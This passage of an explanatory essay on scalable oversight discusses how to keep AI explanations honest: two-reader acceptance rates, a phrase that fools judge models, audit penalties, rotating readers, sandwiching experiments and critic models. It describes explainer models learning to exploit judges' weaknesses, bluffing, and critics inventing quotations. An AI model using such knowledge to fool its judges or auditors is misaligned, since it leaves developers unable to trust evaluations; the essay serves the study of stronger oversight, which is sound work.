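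| Rule | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Share of accepted explanations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| Both must accept, independent errors | 81 | 4 | 95% |
| Both must accept, overlapping errors | 81 | 15 | 84% |

Requiring both audiences to accept an explanation lowers completeness from 90% to 81%, a loss of 9 right explanations, whether or not their errors overlap. The requirement removes 16 wrong explanations if the errors are independent, but only 5 if they overlap.

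The 4% and 15% figures apply before training. Rewarding a model for convincing both readers will lead it to produce more explanations that fool both, so using two readers offers limited protection even if their errors are independent.

Readers from different model families may share a weakness, since models' errors tend to be correlated. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, Llama 3 70B accepted "Thought process:" on 73% of questions and Qwen2.5-72B on 67%, so both must have accepted it on at least 40%. A panel that included Claude 4 and required every member to agree would have accepted it on at most 0.5%. For this weakness, adding one robust reader helps more than adding several vulnerable ones. Zhao and colleagues also found that majority voting was not a reliable defence.

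### Expert audits and changing readers

A cheap reader can judge every explanation while experts check a random sample. If an expert check costs 20 times as much as a cheap one, auditing one explanation in 20 doubles the cost of judging. The developer can use the audits to measure how often the cheap reader is wrong and decide when to stop.

Audits can also affect the reward, but a small number then needs a large penalty. Suppose a wrong explanation earns 1 point when it passes and loses P points when an expert catches it, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Let q be the share of explanations audited and s the chance that an expert spots the error. Bluffing stops paying when

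q·s·(1 + P) > 1

With 5% audited and an 80% chance of detection, P has to be more than 24. Penalties this large and rare would probably make training unstable. Experts whose verdicts affect the reward become part of the training audience, so the developer needs a separate sample of audits that never affects the reward.

Replacing readers between rounds prevents the explainer from perfecting tricks against one of them, but only if the new reader has different weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one exploitable pattern blocked. When they blocked the pattern the model had exploited first, it moved to another after a delay of only 10 to 20 steps. Each new reader should therefore be tested on the explanations that fooled earlier readers as well as on a new attack.

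Developers can also keep the reader and change what it rewards. Yang and colleagues randomly ignored 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, which slowed exploitation but did not prevent it. On science questions, their largest model's outside score fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change.

### People with AI assistants

When explanations are too difficult for the available people to judge, an AI assistant may help them. Testing whether it does requires someone who knows the right verdicts. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a second group, the experts. The first group tries to get reliable work from the model, using any method except help from the experts, who only score the result at the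 end.

For example, people with no medical training might try to make a model give sound medical advice, and doctors would then assess the advice. Cotra stresses that the training should use no data from the experts. If it did, success would be weak evidence about tasks beyond every available expert.

In the discussion of the proposal, one commenter compared the problem to that of a business owner who needs a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the contract should achieve but can't easily tell whether the wording achieves it. Although people have faced this problem for centuries, the commenter thought an owner who was also a legal expert would still usually get a much better contract.

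Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), using answer keys in place of experts. Participants chatted with an unreliable model while answering either specialized exam questions or, under a five-minute limit, questions about a 5,000-word story. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

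The results for each task come from only four people, because the researchers excluded one person from each group who did very well without help. The model was also not trained on the participants' approval, so it had no opportunity to learn how to mislead them. The experiment is evidence that an assistant can help people judge better, but not that it would still do so if it had learned to mislead them.

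### Whether the critic becomes the real audience

Some assistants specialize in finding faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when a model suggested criticisms. The larger models still appeared able to detect flaws that their criticisms left out. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), models trained as critics caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead people. Teams of people and critics caught about as many bugs as the critics alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

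The debate experiments with model judges give reasons for caution. Some critics learned to invent quotations, and some judges checked a solution less often after a critic had spoken. If people react the same way as those judges, the explainer only has to satisfy the critic.

Suppose a critic flags 80 of 100 wrong explanations, and people without its help catch half of any wrong explanations they read. If people keep reading carefully and confirm every flaw the critic finds, they should catch about 10 of the remaining 20, leaving 10 undetected. If they look only where the critic points, all 20 get through. The critic is then the audience the explanations must satisfy, even though a person still gives the final verdict.

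A developer can test for this with wrong explanations that the critic has passed. One group of people judges them with the critic's report and another without it. If the first group catches far fewer errors, people are relying on the critic's lack of objections. The developer can also give people correct explanations with invented objections, to see whether they reject the explanations without checking the objections. Asking people to record their own verdict before they see the critic's report may help, but it takes more time.

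### What a passed test can establish

These tests cover only the attacks that someone tried. Kirchner and colleagues say that their attacks were "far from complete" and that no simple method can establish robustness to every prover of the same kind. A different starting model, a longer run or an unfamiliar style could expose an error that the tests missed.

The tests still support some conclusions. A successful attack proves that the audience has a weakness. Running the same attacks on two candidate audiences shows which is harder to fool by those methods. A failed attack indicates how much effort those methods would need, which is useful if the real explainer is no more capable than the attacking one and trains for no longer. That estimate becomes unreliable if the two explainers start with different writing habits, because whether a model finds a weakness depends on what it already tends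 to write.

Sampling can also quantify the remaining risk. If readers reject all of 300 randomly chosen wrong explanations, their true acceptance rate for that kind of explanation is below 1% with about 95% confidence, because readers with a 1% acceptance rate would reject all 300 only 4.9% of the time. This result applies only to explanations from the same source, so the developer needs a new sample once training has changed the explainer.
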